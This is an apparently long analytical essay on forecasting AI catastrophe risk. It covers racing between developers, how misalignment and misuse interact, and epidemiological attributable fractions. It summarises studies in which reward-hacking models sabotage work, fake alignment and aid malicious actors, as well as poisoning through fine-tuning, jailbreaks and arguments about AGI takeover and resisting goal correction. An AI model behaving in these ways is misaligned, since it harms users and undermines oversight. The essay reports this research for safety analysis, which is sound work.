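### A laboratory race

These models assume that developers calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do in a small race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance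 of being the last.

The player who had gone further won a bonus worth £2, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

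Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% maximum groups, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with the 90% maximum. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups.

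The paper's main findings come from analyses that were not planned in advance. In these, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to take risks throughout, the association was weaker and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, each step ahead was associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe in the estimate.

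The experiment is limited evidence about AI developers. Every participant had a rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people less safe than they would be alone, which is the comparison in the formula above. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the loser as well. And two strangers playing for a few pounds don't have safety teams, regulators or reputations to protect. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, but forecasters can't use it to work out how much to raise P(misalignment | race).

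### From haste to misuse

Racing can also give malicious people access to dangerous AI systems, even if the companies developing those systems mean no harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company under pressure to develop AI quickly might spend less on information security. If one of its systems then leaked, someone with malicious intent could use it to cause harm.

Security is vulnerable to this pressure because it takes a long time to improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

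People can misuse an AI system after a leak or through ordinary access, and a developer can misuse its own system. Doubling the chance of a leak would therefore not necessarily double the forecaster's misuse risk, even if nothing else changed. A state that races for a decisive strategic advantage is seeking the power to dominate everyone else. If it wins and uses its AI to seize permanent control, that is a misuse catastrophe without a leak.

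Racing can leave an AI system both poorly secured and poorly aligned. Someone might then steal it for an attack and lose control of it. Racing can therefore raise the probability of misuse, of misalignment, and of both occurring together.

### Should a careful developer race to win?

Despite these risks, someone could still want the most careful developer to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it seems better for the safest team to get there first. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. A careful company that succeeds commercially could also push its competitors to compete on safety.

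Another argument for speed is that slowing AI progress could also slow alignment research. Researchers may need very capable systems to study, and those systems may be able to do some of the research themselves.

A careful developer that enters the race to reduce the risk of catastrophe has to assume that its entry won't make everyone hurry so much that the benefit is lost. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30% if a careless rival wins and 10% if the careful developer does. If the careful developer enters and has a 50% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, the two risks might rise to 40% and 20%. The overall risk would then be 30%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

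Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own interests. A technical solution to alignment would not by itself prevent misuse, a preventive war by a rival that fears losing, or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Dealing with these dangers also takes laws and international agreements, which better AI can't speed up much. Winning may also be worth less than it seems, because a decisive advantage might require a large lead, and rivals could close the gap by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centers.

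Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To account for the dangers of a race, they reduce the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. Racing is still each side's best choice, since 1 is better than 0. But they consider it possible that a catastrophe would be worse than losing to the rival. The payoff when both race could then fall below 0, and racing would no longer be the best choice against a rival that races.

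Their case therefore depends on the rival not being certain to race. They grant that racing might be justified if it were, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that deterrence and cooperation can influence the rival's choice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the race it was meant to win. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

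This reply is convincing against racing as a general policy. It is weaker against racing by a developer that is much safer than its rivals and hardly affects their speed by taking part. But a developer has an obvious motive to believe that it is in this position, and all its competitors can believe the same about themselves.

### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei's essay argues for building AI but concludes that developers must slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic did so on its own, delaying pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. *Anthropic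 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced an earlier pause at his company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

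The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a far longer slowdown. The group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require international coordination.

A delay at one company can have little effect on when the world first gets dangerous AI if its competitors keep going. In a far more drastic case in Gan's model, one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero for the whole period. The other two reduce the share of their computing power used for this research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A developer that gave up runtime search while its rivals kept it could face a similar problem.

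Rules that apply to everyone can have limited effects too. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated a 60-day wait using the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with slightly older models. After some earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing at all the leading companies, along with serious preventative controls to make use of the extra time.

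Anthropic's delay could improve safety in ways other than postponing dangerous capabilities. If six weeks of security work stops someone from stealing the model, it could prevent a misuse catastrophe without slowing the race. Better alignment could also make Anthropic's own system safer, though not a rival's.

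## How misalignment and misuse affect each other

A race can make misalignment and misuse more likely at the same time, but each can also change the probability of the other. A system that does not reliably keep to its developer's limits may help an attacker, and an attacker who tampers with a system's training may leave it misaligned. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. A system that follows orders perfectly is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is more useful to a person who wants to do so.

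### When misalignment makes misuse easier

Developers train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past these refusals. A jailbroken system follows a learned tendency to do what the user asks when its developer wanted it to refuse. That makes it misaligned in the broad sense that includes learned tendencies, even if it has no aims of its own.

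Misalignment that starts in a setting unrelated to misuse might also make a system more willing to help attackers. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write a program that exits before any test runs, so that no test can fail. The researchers told models about such cheats, either in their instructions or through invented articles and blog posts added to their training data. They then trained the models on coding tasks where the cheats worked, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

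The researchers then tested the models on matters unrelated to those tasks. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models that had learned to cheat showed strong misalignment on all the tests. They sabotaged work, acted as if they shared their developer's aims when they didn't, and cooperated with malicious actors, although nobody had trained them to help attackers.

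The three remedies that worked were preventing the cheating, giving the models more varied safety training, and telling them during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, didn't stop the cheating but kept it from leading to other bad behavior. What a model learns from cheating may therefore depend on whether the cheating counts as disobedience.

Outside researchers can't repeat this experiment exactly because they don't have the weights of Anthropic's models or the details of its training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a smaller version with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta has released publicly, and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, where higher is worse. One of the scores was for cooperating with people who try to misuse the model for clearly harmful aims.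 In five training runs, models that learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, the averages were close to those of models that never cheated.

Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, its averages were between 0.37 and 0.55, and it did worse than the other cheating models on all ten measures. One of these was cooperation with misuse, so an attempt to prevent misalignment had made the model more willing to help people misuse it.

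Other attempts have found a weaker effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but this didn't consistently make them misaligned. One of the most misaligned models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague for breaking the law 65% of the time in one of them. The institute also had to correct the original grading, which sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misalignment.

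*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no misaligned behavior on its tests, but its models rarely managed to cheat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

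So learning to cheat can make a model more willing to help with misuse, but it doesn't always. These tests measure willingness, and a willing model may still be unable to help with a catastrophic attack.

### When misuse causes misalignment

Attackers can also make a system misaligned on purpose. AI companies often let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious customer could poison a model this way, with examples that are wrong but look innocent enough to get past the company's filters. Grey and Segerie likewise describe misuse enabling misalignment by corrupting training.

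Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on bad examples in one area can make it behave badly in others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

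How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When they mixed good and bad health advice, 25% bad advice was enough to cause some misalignment, while with code it took 75%. They caution that poisoning can work with much smaller fractions.

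To find out why such narrow training has such broad effects, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The pattern also responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Poisoned training data and a jailbreak prompt may therefore work partly through the same mechanism.

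The toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though tests still found a misalignment rate of 0%. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the early effects of an attack. However, training on just 120 more examples, all of secure code, reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%.

The effect of this training varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently, both very large. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 misaligned, perhaps because many of the test questions were also about safety and harm. With insecure code, stopping the training early usually prevented misalignment, and the models still learned an average of 93% of the task. Careful developers can use early stopping to reduce the risk of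 misalignment, but someone who wants a misaligned model has no reason to use it.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior. Their measure is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 if it made the behavior as frequent as possible. Averaged over the datasets and behaviors, it ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. Qwen's score may be low only because the fine-tuning method didn't reach much of its unusual architecture, and Ministral's may be high partly because the model lost ability. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship between model size and the effect of fine-tuning.

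The risk of catastrophic misuse depends more on which behaviors change than on the average change. Deception increased in every model. Dangerous responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased least, and no model averaged above 0.176 on them. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned without becoming much more willing to help with such weapons.

A single misalignment rate hides these differences. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behavior. The rate also depends on the training data. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.306 over the 13 datasets. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the same model on risky financial advice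 raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

These figures mostly measure how models answer questions, and none of them is the probability that an attacker could turn a system into one that takes over. A model that praises human extinction in a chat may not be able to cause it, or even be trying to. The experiments do make it more plausible that one catastrophe could involve both pathways. If an attacker poisoned a powerful system and it then pursued aims its developer never intended, the case would involve both misuse and misalignment, so it would belong in the overlap.

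### How alignment could make misuse more likely

If misalignment helps attackers, better alignment might seem certain to reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it could do the opposite. Their argument concerns AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities:

1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.

2. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An AGI whose goals differ from its designers' would therefore have a reason to take control, and people could not stop it.

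3. An aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with, so it has no reason to take over against their wishes.

4. If those people want to dominate everyone else, an aligned AGI will help them succeed.

5. They could not do this with a badly misaligned AGI, because it would not reliably carry out their plans.

Making AGI more aligned would then lower the risk that it takes over and raise the risk that somebody uses it to take over.

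Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the second premise against the objection that an AGI might gain little from extreme power that it couldn't get from a moderate amount. They reply that some goals have no natural limit. An AGI with the goal "maximize pleasure" could always use more power, unlike one with the goal "have fun tonight". They also think that a sufficiently superior AGI could take over without sacrificing much. They regard the argument about takeover as credible but not established.

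Whether the fourth premise holds depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. If it were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, it would not help some of them dominate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, so they claim only that alignment plausibly raises misuse risk in practice, rather than by definition, depending on the technique and on who can use it.

Both risks also depend on whether an AI's goals change with its owner's. Suppose an AI shares its owner's goal of curing cancer, and the owner later decides to seize power. If the AI's goals are fixed, it will keep trying to cure cancer, and the owner will have a misaligned system. If its goals follow the owner's, it will help the owner seize power. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction so that developers can fix mistakes in the systems' goals, but this also lets whoever controls a system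 give it worse goals.

Several current techniques can similarly be used for good or harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Harmlessness training limits its usefulness to attackers, but a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo that training. A developer could also use the same method to train a model for harmful purposes. In representation engineering, researchers directly change a model's internal activity, which can make the model more or less honest.

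Other approaches may avoid the problem. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behavior stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, which would make jailbreaks harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct way for it to cause a misuse catastrophe. They also mention, as another option, building AI that follows heuristics and does not plan.

Different kinds of misuse require different access to a model. Anyone who can send it prompts can try to jailbreak it. Training it with feedback requires access to fine-tuning, and changing its internal activity requires access to its weights. Normally only the developer has the weights, unless someone steals them or the developer publishes them. The same alignment technique could therefore add little misuse risk at a well-guarded company with strong outside oversight, but much more if the weights were public.

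Laws and institutions can often reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest independent risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm. They don't estimate how much alignment raises the risk of misuse, a question they call speculative. Even if every alignment technique raised the risk of misuse somewhat, using these techniques could still be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of takeover by more.

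### Outside attackers and people in command

The reward-hacking experiments suggest that misalignment can help people misuse AI, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can. Both can be right, because people who misuse AI need different things from it. Terrorists who want to make a pathogen may need only a few dangerous answers, so a system that refuses 99 times and helps on the hundredth could be enough. A ruler who wants AI to run a police state needs it to follow orders every day for years. A system that obeys erratically would be a poor tool and might turn against the ruler.

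| How the system behaves | What outside attackers can get | What people in command can get |
|---|---|---|
| Its refusals sometimes fail, and it follows long plans unreliably | Occasional dangerous help | Little help with long plans |
| It obeys its commanders and nobody else | No help, unless they steal it or its commanders allow it | Help with anything, including seizing power |
| It reliably refuses to help anyone cause a catastrophe | No help | No help, unless they retrain it |

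Making a partly unreliable AI system fully obedient would make it harder for outside attackers, such as terrorists, to misuse but easier for a would-be dictator in command of it. Misuse overall could become more or less likely, depending on which danger was greater to begin with. Under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition of misuse, the change could look like a reduction even if it let a developer seize power.

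A partly aligned system could also combine the dangers of an aligned system and a misaligned one. It might follow instructions well enough to carry out long plans while its refusals remained easy to get around, so both outside attackers and those in command could use it to cause a catastrophe. But a system that hardly follows instructions at all is of little use to anyone. The fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues tested gave fewer coherent answers on average than the originals, so an attacker who damages a model in this way may also make it less useful.

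The system that refuses to help anyone cause a catastrophe is safest against both groups, but its developers could retrain it to obey, and so could a thief who copied the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a highly capable AGI with its own stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But an AI that resists changes to its goals is also harder to correct if those goals are wrong.

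### Positive and negative dependence

Learning that one pathway has caused a catastrophe can make the other more likely (positive dependence) or less likely (negative dependence). As an example of negative dependence, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the probability of catastrophic misuse may increase if we learn that takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic.

If AI takeover is unrealistic, misuse could become more or less likely, depending on why. If developers can make AGI do what they want, the people in command will have a powerful tool, so misuse becomes more likely. If AI will never be powerful enough to take over, it will also be less useful to someone who wants to seize power, so misuse becomes less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside this second possibility because they assume for the sake of argument that AI will become very powerful.

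The forecaster who gave powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving can show how both kinds of dependence fit together. The earlier calculation treated misalignment and misuse as independent once such AI had arrived, with chances of 60% and 40% of causing a catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, the forecaster now thinks that AI which people can control is easier to misuse:

| If powerful AI arrives | Chance of this case | Chance that misuse causes a catastrophe |
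|---|---|---|
| Misalignment causes a catastrophe | 60% | 20% |
| Misalignment doesn't cause a catastrophe | 40% | 70% |

The overall chance of misuse, given powerful AI, is still 60% × 20% + 40% × 70% = 40%. But the overlap is now 20% × 60% × 20% = 2.4%, half the earlier 4.8%. The total risk therefore rises from 15.2% to 17.6%, even though the forecaster's separate estimates for misalignment and misuse haven't changed.

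Suppose the forecaster already knows that powerful AI will arrive. If they then learn that misalignment won't cause a catastrophe, their probability of a misuse catastrophe rises from 40% to 70%. This is the negative dependence that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

If a forecaster doesn't know whether powerful AI will arrive, learning that there will be no misalignment catastrophe lowers their probability of a misuse catastrophe from 8% to about 6.4%. This is because the absence of a misalignment catastrophe is evidence that powerful AI won't arrive, and it cuts the probability of arrival from 20% to about 9%. Multiplying that by the 70% probability of a misuse catastrophe if powerful AI arrives without a misalignment catastrophe gives about 6.4%. The two pathways are therefore negatively dependent in futures with powerful AI, but positively dependent across all futures.

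The forecaster can't use even the 70% to predict what would happen if developers set out to prevent misalignment, because it covers every future with powerful AI in which misalignment doesn't cause a catastrophe, whatever the reason. The chance of catastrophic misuse could be higher than 70% if developers prevented misalignment by building systems that obey whoever gives them orders, or much lower if they built systems that reliably refuse to help anyone cause a catastrophe.

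## Why a pathway's share is not the risk its removal would prevent

Finding out that a future has no misalignment is different from taking misalignment out of a future that has it. Neither is the same as counting how many catastrophes involve misalignment. A forecaster could therefore answer three separate questions:

1. How often is misalignment present when a catastrophe happens?

2. How likely is a catastrophe in futures that happen to lack misalignment?

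3. How likely would a catastrophe be if someone took misalignment away?

Anyone who makes the subtraction claim answers the first question and uses the result as an answer to the last.

### One hundred futures

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures, 20 of which end in catastrophe. Of those catastrophes, 12 involve only misalignment, 5 involve only misuse, and 3 involve both. Misalignment is present in 15 of the 20 catastrophes (75%) and misuse in 8 (40%). The two percentages add up to 115% because both include the 3 mixed catastrophes.

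The effect of removing misalignment depends on what happened in those 3 futures. Each catastrophe may have needed both pathways. For example, a misaligned system might design a pathogen but need a human accomplice to release it, so removing either the system's misaligned aims or the accomplice would have prevented the catastrophe. Or either pathway may have been enough on its own. Terrorists might release a deadly pathogen just as a misaligned system seizes the world's weapons, so stopping only one of them would still have left a catastrophe.

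| | The 3 mixed catastrophes needed both pathways | Either pathway would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Removing misalignment prevents | 15 | 12 |
| Removing misuse prevents | 8 | 5 |
| Sum of the two, as a percentage of the 20 | 115% | 85% |
| Risk that survives without misalignment | 25% | 40% |
| Risk that survives without misuse | 60% | 75% |

The probabilities of the events are the same in both columns. Even if a forecaster published the chance of a catastrophe involving misalignment, of one involving misuse, and of one involving both, readers couldn't tell whether 25% or 40% of the risk would remain if misalignment were removed. They would also need to know what would have happened in the futures involving both if one of the pathways had been missing.

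The sum of 115% is valid here, but removing both pathways could not prevent 23 catastrophes, since there are only 20. The earlier forecaster who gave misalignment 12%, misuse 8% and racing 10% was wrong to add them to get a 30% risk. But if preventing the race would prevent half of the 20% total, all three figures could be correct removal effects, and they would sum to 150% of the risk.

Removal effects can also add up to exactly 100% when the pathways overlap. In the 3 mixed futures, people might have been using AI for an attack that was going to fail, while misalignment alone caused the catastrophe. Removing misalignment would then prevent 15 catastrophes, and removing misuse would prevent only 5 of the 8 in which it was present.

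These figures hold only if removing misalignment causes no new catastrophes. If developers removed it by making AI systems obey whoever commands them, someone might use those systems to seize permanent power in 2 of the 80 futures that would otherwise have been safe. Removing misalignment would then prevent a net 13 catastrophes if the mixed ones needed both pathways, or 10 if either pathway was enough. The surviving fraction would be 35% in the first case and 50% in the second.

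### Futures that happen to lack misalignment

A forecaster also can't find the removal effect by looking only at futures without misalignment. Suppose AI systems are misaligned in 50 of the 100 futures, and 15 of those 50 end in catastrophe. The other 50 include the 5 catastrophes that involve only misuse, so their risk is 10%. Since the overall risk is 20%, a forecaster might conclude that removing misalignment would halve it.

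But removing misalignment leaves 5 or 8 catastrophes, not 10. The 50 futures without misalignment have 5 misuse catastrophes. The 50 misaligned futures, once fixed, would have 3 more if either pathway alone was enough to cause the mixed catastrophes, and none if both were needed. To get 10, the forecaster would have to assume that the fixed futures would be as dangerous as the other 50, with 5 misuse catastrophes of their own.

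Statisticians distinguish these two quantities with the "do" notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

P(catastrophe | no misalignment) = 10%

P(catastrophe | do(no misalignment)) = 5% or 8%

The probability of catastrophe in futures that lack misalignment for whatever reason differs from the probability across all futures after someone has removed misalignment. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* uses the second kind of probability to define how much disease an intervention could avoid. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) point out in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that, without this distinction, one could calculate how much heart disease is attributable to visiting the doctor. People who never see a doctor may well have less heart disease, but banning appointments would not reduce it.

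The error can go in either direction. In the example, the futures without misalignment make removing misalignment look less effective than it is. If most of those futures were safe only because nobody had built powerful AI, they would make it look more effective than it is.

For this reason, researchers who estimate the effect of a policy compare the same population at the same time, with and without the policy. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new road. Comparing illness from air pollution today with illness ten years after the road opens would mix up the road's effect with that of changes in the vehicles people drive.

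### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have studied these problems for decades, because they often want to know how much of a disease is due to a particular cause. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, which Levine (2006) defines in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* as:

(risk in the whole population − risk among unexposed people) / risk in the whole population

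For misalignment in the 100 futures, this is (20% − 10%)/20% = 50%. According to Levine, people commonly interpret such a figure either as the part of the disease that the cause explains or as the part that would disappear if the cause did. The second interpretation is correct only if the risk among exposed people would fall to the level among unexposed people while nothing else changed. This assumption failed for the 50 misaligned futures.

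According to Levine, attributable fractions for different causes usually add up to more than 100% because most diseases occur only when several things go wrong. If a heart attack required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, treating either would have prevented it, so it counts toward both fractions. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites worldwide figures for deaths from esophageal cancer. Smoking accounts for 39.1%, alcohol for 31.8%, a diet low in fruit for 19.0%, high body mass index for 18.6% and chewing tobacco for 7.3%. These five causes alone add up to 115.8%.

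Lee and Wu propose a way to divide up a disease so that the parts add up to 100%, by giving combinations of causes their own parts. They apply it to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, where many men smoke, chew betel quid (a stimulant made with areca nut), or do both:

| Cause | Part of oral cancer deaths |
|---|---|
| Smoking, without betel quid playing a role | 19.7% |
| Betel quid, without smoking playing a role | 18.5% |
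| Smoking and betel quid acting together | 27.1% |
| Neither | 34.7% |

If nobody chewed betel quid, deaths would fall by 45.6%, because the cancers that need both causes would disappear too. Subtracting only the 18.5% would miss more than half of that benefit. If nobody smoked, deaths would fall by 46.8%. Eliminating both habits would reduce deaths by 65.3%, well short of the 92.4% total of the separate reductions. Lee and Wu caution that their method relies on several assumptions that are difficult to check, but it reports the combined cases separately. A forecaster could do the same by publishing 12%, 5% and 3% for the 100 futures, along with a judgment about whether the 3% needed both pathways.

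Attributable fractions can also fail to add up when nobody has more than one exposure. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, imagine a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, and a separate 30% have an exposure that triples it. A standard formula gives attributable fractions of 0.167 and 0.375, which add up to 0.542, but the fraction for the two exposures together is only 0.445.

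To see why, suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a 1% risk of cancer if they have neither exposure:

- The 500 people with neither exposure get 5 cancers.
- The 200 people with the first exposure get 4 cancers, 2 of them because of it.
- The 300 people with the second exposure get 9 cancers, 6 of them because of it.

Removing both exposures would therefore prevent 8 of the 18 cancers, or 0.444 (Erren and Morfeld's 0.445 differs only by rounding). Removing only the first would prevent 2 of the 18 (0.111), and removing only the second would prevent 6 (0.333), which add up to the same 8. The formula gives higher figures, 2 of 12 (0.167) for the first and 6 of 16 (0.375) for the second, because it applies the ordinary 1% risk to everyone without the exposure in question and so ignores the extra cancers from the other one.

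So the removal effects in this example are additive, but the published fractions can't be added because they are fractions of different totals. A forecaster could easily make the same mistake with AI. They might estimate misalignment's share in a world where nobody misuses AI and misuse's share in a world where AI is aligned, then present both as shares of the risk in the actual world.

Levine adds that an attributable fraction can be large just because the cause is defined broadly. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%, which would not help explain what causes the disease. A broader definition of misalignment can likewise raise its share without any change in the futures themselves. Suppose the attackers used a jailbreak in 4 of the 5 futures with only misuse. If a jailbroken system counts as misaligned, misalignment is present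 in 19 of the 20 catastrophes instead of 15.

Even with a precise definition, the effect of removing the cause depends on how it is removed. Levine gives the example of obesity, which a country might reduce through better diets and more exercise, liposuction, or a disaster that caused food shortages. Each would change the number of deaths by a different amount, and the attributable fraction may not match any of those amounts. Different ways of removing misalignment would likewise have different effects on misuse, so forecasters can't estimate how much risk removing it would prevent until they specify the method.

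### The order of removal

One way to make the parts add up is to imagine removing the causes one after another and to give each cause credit for what it prevents when its turn comes. Epidemiologists call the results sequential attributable fractions. The order matters, as it does in the 100 futures:

| | The 3 mixed catastrophes needed both pathways | Either pathway would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
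| Remove misalignment, then misuse | Misalignment 15, misuse 5 | Misalignment 12, misuse 8 |
| Remove misuse, then misalignment | Misalignment 12, misuse 8 | Misalignment 15, misuse 5 |
| Average of the two orders | Misalignment 13.5, misuse 6.5 | Misalignment 13.5, misuse 6.5 |

Each row adds up to 20. If the mixed catastrophes needed both pathways, the pathway removed first gets the credit for preventing them. If either pathway was enough, the catastrophes continue until both are removed, so the pathway removed second gets the credit. The average gives each pathway half the credit in both cases. The single figure for the effect of competing for a prize in Gan's model of the race between AI labs was calculated this way.

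The averages are a reasonable way to divide responsibility among the pathways, but they don't measure how much risk removing one would prevent. Misalignment's average share is 13.5 out of 20, or 67.5%. The subtraction claim therefore implies that 32.5% of the risk would remain without misalignment, but the correct figure is 25% in one case and 40% in the other.

No other way of dividing up the mixed catastrophes would solve this. If the forecaster assigned all 3 to misalignment, its share would be 75% and misuse's would be 25%. If those catastrophes needed both pathways, removing misalignment would prevent 75% of all catastrophes, which matches its share, but removing misuse would prevent 40%. Shares have to add up to 100%, so they can't all equal removal effects that add up to 115% or 85%.

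The number of possible orders grows quickly as causes are added. Ferguson and colleagues studied ten risk factors for the most common type of stroke, using data from 32 countries. Ten factors can go in about 3.6 million orders, so the researchers averaged the results over a random sample of 10,000 orders. They estimated that 88.6% of these strokes would not happen in a population that had never had any of the ten factors. High blood pressure had the largest average fraction, at 23.0%, followed by physical inactivity at 19.5%.

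Ferguson and colleagues also allowed for how risk factors affect each other. Improving people's diets, for example, prevents some strokes directly, but it also lowers blood pressure, so a later blood pressure treatment prevents fewer strokes. When they ignored these indirect effects, the average fraction for physical inactivity fell from 19.5% to 16.5%, while the total for all ten factors stayed at 88.6%. A forecaster could therefore be right about the total risk but wrong about how much of it removing one cause would prevent.

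These estimates depend on a diagram of which factors affect which. Ferguson and colleagues had data on thousands of patients, yet they describe their diagram as at best a rough approximation. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to draw a similar diagram with no cases to study.

### When survival chances multiply

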